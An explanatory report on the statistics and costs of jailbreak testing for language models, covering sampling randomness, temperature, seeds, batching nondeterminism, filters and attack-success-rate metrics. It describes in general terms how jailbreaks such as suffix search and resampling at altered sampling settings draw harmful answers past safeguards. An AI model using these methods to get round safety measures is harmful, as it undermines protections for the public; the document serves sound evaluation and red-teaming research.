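# Why testing language models for jailbreaks is slow and statistically unreliable

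## What a jailbreak test is and where its costs arise

A jailbreak test checks whether people can get an AI language model to give harmful help that it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside bodies run them to verify developers' claims. The result is usually the percentage of harmful requests on which an attack worked. That percentage often changes when the same test is repeated on the same model, or when testers choose different requests, attacks or grading rules. A reader who does not know those choices can't tell much from the number.

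### How a language model produces text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as a loop. The model takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each new token therefore depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. The loop ends when the model selects a special end token or reaches a length limit.

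*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one turn of this loop with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model assigns a raw score of 2.0 to "cat", 1.0 to "ball" and 0.1 to "car". A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all words)

T is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next token. At T = 1 the formula gives probabilities of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The software then draws a token at random using those probabilities, so about one time in three it picks something other than "cat". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to about 0.50. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the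 most likely token, so in principle identical prompts give identical answers.

One sampled token can change the whole answer, because every later token depends on it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with a refusal and a 10% chance of opening as if to help. If ten people send that request, nine might get refusals and one might get instructions.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

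Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists the main technical ones. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it is likely to refuse harmful requests. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. Monitors check the model's reasoning before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also counts measures that keep malicious users from reaching the system and measures that keep the other safeguards working over time.

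Testers therefore have to specify the target model, which is the model under test together with its settings and safeguards. The same model with its filters switched off is a different target. Testing the bare model can show how well refusal training works, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how well the product that customers use resists jailbreaks.

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks place the request in a fictional setting, some disguise it in another encoding, and many combine several techniques. Static attacks are fixed in advance, while adaptive attacks change in response to what the target model does, as when a person reads a refusal and rephrases the request.

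Serious harmful projects take many questions, so a jailbreak that works once, on one question, may be of little use to an attacker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's work, Davies therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. There is no agreed threshold for "most". Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's announcement, require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Under that rule, a method that worked on 70% of chemistry requests would not count, although it would still worry the developer. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak should therefore state the threshold they used.

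### One test from start to finish

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the parts of a jailbreak test in the order a tester works through them.

The tester begins by choosing harmful requests, which are what the attacker wants before any jailbreak is applied. Writing good ones is slow. Timm and colleagues assembled 360, spread evenly over five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. For the more technical half, a language model drafted candidates, other models rated them, staff picked the best, and two outside experts reviewed each of those. The experts looked for requests that are harmful even without a stated malicious purpose. If a request is harmful only because of its stated purpose, an attacker can delete the purpose and ask an innocent-looking question, and a grader then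 has trouble judging whether the answer was a failure.

Next the tester applies an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this as a transformation that turns the plain request into an altered prompt. Some attacks change the target's settings instead. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, because running an adaptive search against a live model for every attack and every request would have cost too much.

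The tester then sends the altered prompts to the target model and stores the answers. The tester also records the settings needed to repeat the test: the temperature, the length limit, any standing instructions and, for models that reason before answering, the amount of reasoning allowed.

A grader, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether each answer counts as a success; many papers call it a "judge". A crude rule might search each answer for phrases typical of refusals. Timm and colleagues instead used three automated scores: how fully the answer complied, how well it addressed the actual request, and how much of the harmful content on a checklist written for that request it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the standard that defines a harmful answer from the grader used to apply it. Testers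 want to know whether answers meet the standard, which any grader can only approximate.

Last, the tester computes the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the grader judged the attack successful. With one attempt per request, this is the one-shot rate. If the tester makes k attempts per request and counts the request as a success when at least one works, it is the any-of-k rate, which is at least as high and often much higher.

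The final number can easily change, as an invented example shows. A tester picks 20 harmful requests, applies one static attack to each, and collects one answer per request at an ordinary temperature. The grader marks 3 of the 20 answers as successes, so the ASR is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. The next day the tester repeats the whole test.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 20 | the same 20 |
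| Attack, settings and grading rule | fixed | unchanged |
| Answers | 20 texts | 20 new texts |
| Requests that succeeded | 4, 11, 17 | 4, 9, 11, 16, 20 |
| Successes | 3 | 5 |
| ASR | 15% | 25% |

The model did not change between the two days. The number of successes varies by chance, and with 20 requests, each success changes the ASR by five percentage points. If every request had exactly a 15% chance of success on every attempt, a repeat run would produce three successes again only about one time in four, and five or more about one time in six. When the grader is a language model, its verdict on the same answer can also change.

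Conventional software is easier to test in this respect. A programmer may need to check only once that a tax calculator returns the right sum for a given income. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same output, repeating the check adds nothing, and a failed check keeps failing until someone fixes the code. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to test them, draws the same contrast for security flaws. Traditional flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, and their severity is fairly easy to judge. In one of the paper's cases, a video-processing application contained an outdated component with a known type of flaw, and the remedy was to update and isolate the component. A harmful answer from a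 language model rarely has such a clear cause, so a tester often can't tell which other prompts would produce it, or whether a change to the model has removed the problem or only made it rarer.

### Finding a weakness, measuring it and ruling it out

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that testers traditionally used it to discover what could go wrong and which attacks worked, and now increasingly use it to produce numbers. Producing numbers requires different work from discovering failures and successful attacks.

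A tester needs only one successful jailbreak to show that a weakness exists. The tester may change anything between attempts, drop whatever fails and stop as soon as something works. The tester then needs a record of the prompt, the settings and the answer, plus a sound argument that the answer is actually harmful. The effort is all in the search, which may take ten minutes or several weeks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who has found a prompt that draws out a harmful answer may still not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again. The tester cannot calculate this rate from the search log either. Suppose a red-teamer succeeds on the 400th attempt. One in 400 is 0.25%, but the first 399 attempts used other prompts, most of them worse, so that figure describes the whole search rather than the final prompt. If reused, the final prompt might work nearly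 every time or not at all.

To measure how common a weakness is, a tester needs a sample of attempts. The tester has to decide beforehand which requests and attack to use, how many attempts to make and what counts as success, and then run every attempt, including the many that look pointless. The resulting ASR estimates the probability that an attack of this kind succeeds on requests of this kind, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is used to estimate survival among patients outside the trial. If the tester never defined those kinds of attack and request, it is unclear what the ASR estimates, however many answers went into it. A careful report also gives a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

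Showing that a weakness is absent is harder than finding or measuring one. If an attack works on one attempt in a hundred, 20 attempts will miss it 82% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.82). More attempts lower that figure but never bring it to zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also explains that changing the temperature reshapes the probabilities but leaves every token with some chance of selection. Developers can cut off the unlikely tokens with other settings, and filters may catch a harmful answer. Still, for most targets, testers can realistically ask only how rare failures are.

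A larger difficulty is that repeating one attack, however many times, gives no evidence about attacks that nobody tried. Timm and colleagues started from 67 building blocks for static attacks and counted more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 specified by an experienced red-teamer. The random draws support an estimate of how common working attacks are within that pool, but not among adaptive attacks, which the pool leaves out, or methods invented later. FAR.AI acknowledges in its announcement that finding no universal jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety". The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks can invalidate a result that was sound at release.

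Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system by technical means alone. They cite a theorem that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. The theorem covers the model but not the filters around it, so it does not prove that every product can be broken in practice. It does support their goal, borrowed from computer security, of making an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. A test can support a claim that a system meets this goal, provided the tester states how much effort, and what kind, went into the failed attempts.

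### Where the time and money go

Jailbreak tests become expensive because the numbers of requests, attacks, repetitions and model settings multiply. A modest plan with 20 requests, 10 attacks, 10 repetitions and 3 settings of the target model produces 20 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 6,000 answers. At two minutes each, a person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to grade them. Timm and colleagues considered testing 1,500 attacks with 360 requests on four models. This would have meant 2.16 million attacked requests before any repetition, and they rejected the plan as prohibitively expensive.

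Testers have to repeat each attack because a single attempt is weak evidence of how often it works, and every attempt is another paid call to the model. Grading each answer takes labour or computing time, and more of both when someone has to check the grader. Experts spend hours writing realistic requests, devising attacks and judging technical answers that a layperson or an automated grader can't assess reliably. Testing under more conditions multiplies all this work, but an attack that fails in a single English message may succeed in another language, over a long conversation or at a different setting. Even a well-funded team runs out of time, because people need days to learn how a particular model responds, and the developer may be changing it during the test and has usually fixed a release date.

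## Why the same prompt gets different answers

A tester who sends the same prompt to the same model twice can get a refusal the first time and a set of instructions the second. The usual cause is the random sampling that picks each token. Answers can still differ when the tester turns sampling off, because the server's arithmetic depends on how many other requests it is handling. Products also have filters that may block one answer and allow the next, and companies change both models and filters while tests are running.

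### Random draws and temperature

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues give an example in which the four most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.06. Many systems sample from only some of the possible tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely, so with k = 3 the fourth token becomes impossible and the other three rise to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it would keep the same three, which total 0.92. If the fourth token began a harmful answer, either setting would cut its chance at this step from 6% to zero. A tester who uses different cut-offs from the product's is therefore testing a different target.

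Temperature also changes how often a model refuses. Suppose the model imagined earlier opens with a refusal nine times in ten at T = 1. Its odds of refusal are then 9 to 1, and at any other temperature T they become 9^(1/T) to 1.

| Temperature | Odds of refusal | Chance of a helpful opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always refuses | 0% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 25% |

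A higher temperature helps the attacker here only because refusal was the likelier opening. If the helpful opening had a 60% chance at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0 would produce it every time, and raising it to 2 would reduce its chance to 55%. A realistic set of requests includes some where refusal is likelier and some where help is, so the overall ASR can move either way. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found this with four automated attacks on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raising the target's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the ASR by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

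Sampling can produce harmful answers even without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small and old open-weight model. With one answer per request, their model-based grader marked none as harmful. With 100 answers per request, it marked at least one as harmful for half of the requests. A manual check put that figure nearer 42%, though they call this estimate informal. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, so it had not been raised to weaken the model. Newer models may behave quite differently, but a single refusal from one of them is still weak evidence that it would refuse the same request a hundred more times.

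### What a random seed fixes

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The sampling software turns each number in the sequence into a choice of token. With the probabilities above, a number below 0.44 might select the first token and a number between 0.44 and 0.77 the second. If the seed, the settings and the probabilities all stay the same, so does the answer.

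*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard sampling function can give different results when a busy server handles several requests together. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, therefore wrote a replacement that always gives the same result for the same input and seed.

Fixing one seed makes a test repeatable, but the result still depends on which seed is chosen. If an attack works on 10% of attempts, it will fail on about nine seeds in ten, and a tester who always uses one of those seeds will never see it work. Many developers always use 42, a habit Gond and colleagues trace to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Using several seeds and recording each one keeps the test repeatable and also shows how much the results vary.

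Automated attacks often alter prompts at random, so they have their own seeds. In most of the set-ups that Monteuuis and colleagues tried, the attack success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points between attack seeds. In one set-up it varied by 50 points, partly because the test used only ten requests, so each request changed the rate by ten points. They advise averaging over at least three attack seeds.

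### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but servers still return different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, is the clearest explanation of why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers do a model's calculations with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

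Servers change the order of additions because they process requests in batches. The software that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) splits up long sums in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the processor may compute a + b and c + d on separate units and then combine them. When it holds four requests, each unit may take a whole sum and add a, b, c and d in sequence. Because of rounding, the two orders can give slightly different totals. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an outside tester can neither see nor control.

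Thinking Machines points out that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result every time, even though the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, which many people had blamed for the different answers. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would also repeat its answers.

The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines ran one harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on a large open-weight model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After answers split, they rarely rejoin. Gond and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers when each request ran alone with its answers on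 a loaded server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none matched directly after it.

Longer outputs give more opportunities for a near tie. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and that changing the number or version of GPUs can also change the answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes another cause in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Those sub-networks have limited capacity, so other requests in the batch can affect which ones a token uses. Results also vary for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each set-up ten times and found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced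 the variance between runs and sometimes increased it.

Commercial services show the same behaviour. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. They avoided jailbreak prompts because the provider's terms forbid them. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Most of these differences in wording don't turn a refusal into help. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, changed the batch conditions for three small models at temperature zero. The safety verdict appeared to change in 0.51% of cases under automated scoring, but Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and found only 17 genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. In a broader comparison of 15 models, also scored automatically, rates ranged from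 zero to 2.39%, and more changes were towards refusal than towards compliance. For a typical jailbreak test, batching is a minor source of error compared with ordinary sampling. It matters more when a tester has selected borderline prompts or needs to reproduce one particular answer.

### What exact repeatability costs

Thinking Machines also built a fix that makes the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this "batch-invariant" code, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. Kadadekar tested the approach on 55 cases already known to be prone to change. Of these, 22 changed with the standard code and none changed with the batch-invariant code.

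Making answers repeatable slows the server down. In Thinking Machines' speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large batches. In another test, only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but all eleven had to use the slower code, and the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates tokens at full speed and, only for requests that need repeatable answers, rechecks them in fixed-size blocks and redoes any that differ. It produced 911 tokens per second in the same test.

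Zhao and colleagues published a different remedy in August 2026. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so the GPU always splits the sums the same way. It handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant code but was usually still slower than ordinary serving. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same.

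Testers who run an open-weight model themselves can choose to accept this tradeoff. Those who use a model through a company's API, the interface that lets programs send requests to the model, depend on the company to offer such a mode.

### Filters and updates

An output filter can block an attack on one run and miss it on the next, even if the filter is consistent, because it checks the model's answer, which varies between runs. One answer may name a dangerous chemical that the filter detects, while another describes it indirectly. If the filter is itself a model that blocks anything scoring above 0.5, small numerical changes could also move a borderline answer's score from 0.49 to 0.51.

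Suppose a model writes a harmful answer on 10% of attempts and the company's filter catches 80% of those, so the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If the company changes the filter and it now catches only 60%, the success rate doubles to 4% even though the model hasn't changed. Monteuuis and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose how their filters work, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell where the variation comes from.

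Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* distinguish refusals that come before any output from refusals that stop an answer partway through. A tester who stores only the final status would record both as blocked, even though in the second case the user may already have received part of a harmful answer.

Companies also replace the models. Anthropic launched new Claude models on four dates between September 22 and November 9, 2026. On September 30 it gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API, after which outsiders can't use the API to rerun tests on that model. Specifying an API version doesn't prevent such changes. Anthropic promises that a version will keep its existing input and output fields, so a tester's code will still work, but the behaviour of a model or filter can change.

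Companies don't announce every change, and they may have good reason not to tell attackers that they have adjusted a filter. Testers can look for unannounced changes by sending a small fixed set of prompts repeatedly at the start, middle and end of a test. If the share of blocked answers jumps from 5% to 40%, the system has probably changed, but small shifts are hard to distinguish from chance.

### How often the decision changes

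*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how often these differences change whether a model refuses. The October 2026 version covers four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections and sent each one to every model at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. This produced 70,080 answers (876 requests × 20 configurations × 4 models). A grading model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

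A request counted as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label. Across all 20 configurations, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. The rates below use only the five answers at each temperature, so each request had fewer chances to flip.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
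| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Larsen also measured how reliable a single answer is. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of one answer matched the most common label among all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, so a test with one answer per request would mislabel about 66 of the 876 requests. This comparison still hides some risk, because a request with 11 refusals and 9 harmful answers counts as a refusal.

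The study's figures are probably a poor guide to a large commercial product under attack, because Larsen tested small models and used no jailbreaks. The instability was also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear whether a model should refuse. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

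The flip rate also depends on how answers are labeled. It averaged 24.9% with three labels. Counting partial help as compliance lowered it to 17.8%, and counting partial help as refusal lowered it to 11.4%. The grader also caused some flips by giving different labels to identical answers. This accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. The true number may be higher because Larsen could check only requests whose five answers matched exactly.

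These limits help explain why Larsen's rates at temperature zero, 5% to 12%, are so much higher than Kadadekar's 0.16%. Larsen compared five answers per request, included many borderline requests and relied on automated labels, whereas Kadadekar discarded almost three-quarters of the apparent changes after reading them. Kadadekar's figure is the better guide to how batching alone affects clear-cut refusals, while Larsen's rates are closer to what a tester will see in the raw output of an automated test.

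### Why temperature zero is a poor main test

In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, against 90.3% at a temperature of 1. The 98.7% figure measures only how well one temperature-zero answer predicts other temperature-zero answers, not how well it predicts what people get from a product that runs at a higher temperature.

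At temperature zero, a tester of the model with a 10% chance of a helpful opening sees a refusal every time and records a success rate of zero. At temperature 1, a user gets the helpful opening one time in ten, and an attacker who is refused can ask again. Lin and colleagues also object that always choosing the most likely token leaves less likely continuations unexplored. Nguyen and colleagues recommend temperature zero as a control but advise against using it as the only test when the product samples at random.

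Testing at temperature zero can also overstate the risk, since a harmful answer that is only slightly more likely than a refusal then appears every time. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, though incoherent answers may explain part of that. Monteuuis and colleagues treat the target's temperature as a secondary detail because changing it didn't alter which attacks ranked highest. That is reasonable for ranking attacks, but a shift of up to 18 points is far too large to ignore when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

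Some products don't let the tester choose the temperature. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, instead ignores the setting for Opus 4.7. A tester who used OpenRouter could report a test as run "at temperature zero" when the model had used its default temperature.

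### What to fix, vary and log

For the main test, the tester should use the product's normal settings and keep them fixed, along with the attack and the grading rule. These settings are the model version, standing instructions, temperature, cut-offs, length limit, amount of reasoning and filters. Where the product allows it, a smaller run at temperature zero is useful for finding faults in the test code or checking the effect of one change to a safeguard.

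Testers should then vary whatever will vary in use. They should collect several answers per prompt with different seeds, run random attacks more than once, and spread requests over different times of day so that server load and brief faults don't affect only one condition. When comparing two models, alternating between them is better than testing one on Monday and the other on Friday. Testers who host the model themselves should use the batch settings that the real service will use, as Kadadekar advises.

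Larsen's full published list of software versions and settings is a good template for a test log, but a log for a commercial product needs more entries.

| Part of the test | What to log |
|---|---|
| Target model | Exact model name and version, provider, any intermediary service, API version, date and time of every request |
| Prompt | Full text as sent, standing instructions, earlier turns, and the template that formats the conversation |
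| Sampling | Temperature, top-k, top-p, seed, length limit, reasoning setting, and whether the service applied or ignored each one |
| Server, if the tester runs it | Serving software and version, GPU type and number, number format, batch size, any deterministic mode |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, whether the model or a filter refused, and whether the refusal came before or during the answer |
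| Attack | Version, seed, limit on attempts and rule for stopping |
| Answers | Full text of every attempt, including partial answers, errors and retries |
| Grader | Model or person, version, instructions, temperature and original verdicts |

Another team can use this log to try to reproduce the answers exactly if it has the same hardware and a deterministic server. For a commercial product, it can usually only repeat the procedure and check whether the success rate is similar. Others can still regrade the stored answers after the company retires the model. Some answers will contain harmful instructions, so the tester should restrict access to those and publish the settings and verdicts separately.

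## Choosing the measure: one try, any of many tries, or a forecast for deployment

When a tester collects several answers to each harmful request, the same answers can produce very different success rates, depending on how success is counted. Suppose a tester sends each of 100 requests ten times, and the grader marks 50 of the 1,000 answers as harmful. The success rate per answer is 5%. If all 50 harmful answers come from five requests, the attack works every time on those five and never on the other 95. If they come from 50 different requests, the attack usually fails on a single try, but an attacker who sends each request ten times can get help with half of them. The tester has to decide, preferably before running the test, whether to measure success per try or over several tries.

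### Defining the quantity first

An ASR estimates a probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues define by the kind of harmful requests, the attacker's resources and knowledge, the standard for success, and the rule for combining several attempts at one request. Two ASRs can be compared only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable. In widely cited jailbreak papers, they found invalid comparisons similar to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one.

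The choice of requests alone can have a large effect. In a large comparison of jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even with no attack, the models complied with 31% to 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten political requests, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a high ASR in that category is weak evidence of danger. Comparing categories is also risky, because testers rarely check that the requests in each are equally severe. A model that seems weaker on hacking than on hate speech may have received milder hacking requests.

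An attacker's resources include the number of attempts, any control over the model's settings, and the chance to practise. If a tester picks the best attack using the same requests that produce the final score, luck inflates the score. Suppose 200 attacks each have a true success rate of 15%, and the tester tries all of them on the same 20 requests. If the results are independent, the best attack will typically succeed on about 8 of the 20, or 40%. On 20 new requests, we would expect it to succeed about 15% of the time.

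### Three ways to combine attempts

The one-shot rate is how often someone who tries once gets harmful help. Testers can estimate it more precisely by averaging over several answers to each request.

The any-of-k rate is the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits cases where an attacker can keep trying and can recognise a useful answer. The all-of-k rate is the share on which all k attempts succeed. It measures how reliable an attack is, which matters when one failed attempt could get the attacker's account banned.

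For a single request, all three follow from p, the chance of success per try. The chance of failing once is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. Any other outcome includes at least one success, so:

chance that at least one of k tries succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

By the same reasoning, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The table uses ten tries.

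| Chance per try | Any of 10 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 65.1% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% |

With enough tries, a small chance of success becomes a near certainty. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries and 98% in 392. An attacker needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

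The formula assumes that p stays the same from one try to the next. It stops working if the company blocks the account, updates a filter or changes the model, or if the attacker learns from each refusal and improves the prompt.

The formula also applies to only one request at a time. A tester who puts the average p for a set of requests into it will overstate the any-of-k rate, unless every request has the same p. In the opening example the average is 5%, and the formula gives 40% for ten tries. But if five requests always succeed and the rest never do, the true figure is 5%. The tester has to calculate the any-of-k rate for each request and then average those rates.

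A tester who has stored n answers to a request can use all of them to estimate the any-of-k rate for a smaller k. The estimate is the exact chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a harmful one. Suppose one of ten answers was harmful and the tester wants the any-of-5 rate. A random five of the ten would include the harmful one half the time, so the estimate is 50%. The formula with p = 10% gives only 41%. This counting method can't estimate the rate for more than n tries.

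Many papers do not make clear which rate they report. The term "Top-1" is especially confusing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu and colleagues use it to mean the share of requests on which any of several attacks works, while another paper uses it for the ASR of the single best attack. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

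### How 392 tries were compared with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues had compared two jailbreak methods using figures that measured different things. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own method, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model, while a well-known rival method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), succeeded on 31%. They concluded that their method was more effective.

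Generation exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. Huang and colleagues drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, which gave 392 answers per request. An automated scorer picked the most promising answer, and a separate grader decided whether it was a success, so the result is close to an any-of-392 rate. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues ran this search for 500 steps and then drew one answer with the final string, so GCG's 31% success rate is a one-try rate. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked. Generation exploitation might still have done better, but we can't tell from the published figures.

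Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated tries. They used the same 100 requests, added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, and drew 49 answers per request at every setting, for a total of about 250,000 answers per model. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose as the temperature increased and the cut-offs on unlikely tokens became looser. The one-shot rate rose more for the smaller 7B model, so the settings themselves had some effect on that model.

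Raising the temperature can increase the any-of-k rate while leaving the average success rate unchanged, because it makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed on some requests and less likely on others. Here is an invented case with ten requests.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per try | 100% for two requests, 0% for eight | 60% for two requests, 10% for eight |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
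| Any-of-49 rate | 20% | 99.5% |
| All-of-49 rate | 20% | almost 0 |

At the higher temperature, each try was less likely to break the two weak requests, but the chance of breaking them within 49 tries barely changed. The eight safe requests became slightly unsafe, and 49 tries were enough to break nearly all of them. The any-of-k rate is most sensitive to changes in the per-try chance of success when that chance is near zero. Raising one request's per-try chance from 0% to 2% increases its chance of being broken within 49 tries by 63 percentage points, while lowering another's from 90% to 50% has practically no effect. In the real data, too, the per-try chance of success fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others.

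Some elaborate attacks may owe much of their reported success to the number of tries. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods and counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 0.88, and many scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model without any attack, 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and got 0.83.

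The two results came from different graders, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The model is old, the temperature is unusually high, and many of the 160 requests were mild. The experiment still shows that an any-of-50 score of 0.6 is no evidence that an attack does anything useful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an any-of-k rate for a new attack also report the rate for plain resampling. The comparison is fair only if both use the same k.

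### How the number of tries changes rankings

Newer small models also comply with harmful requests when the requests are repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak to five open-weight models. They took one answer per request at temperature 0, then drew 10,000 at temperature 1.

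| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost equally safe in the first column, but their rates range from 18% to 74% in the second. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B until about 1,000 tries, and to more requests after that. These figures depend heavily on the grader. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 10,000 tries will produce a false success on 63% of requests that never get a harmful answer.

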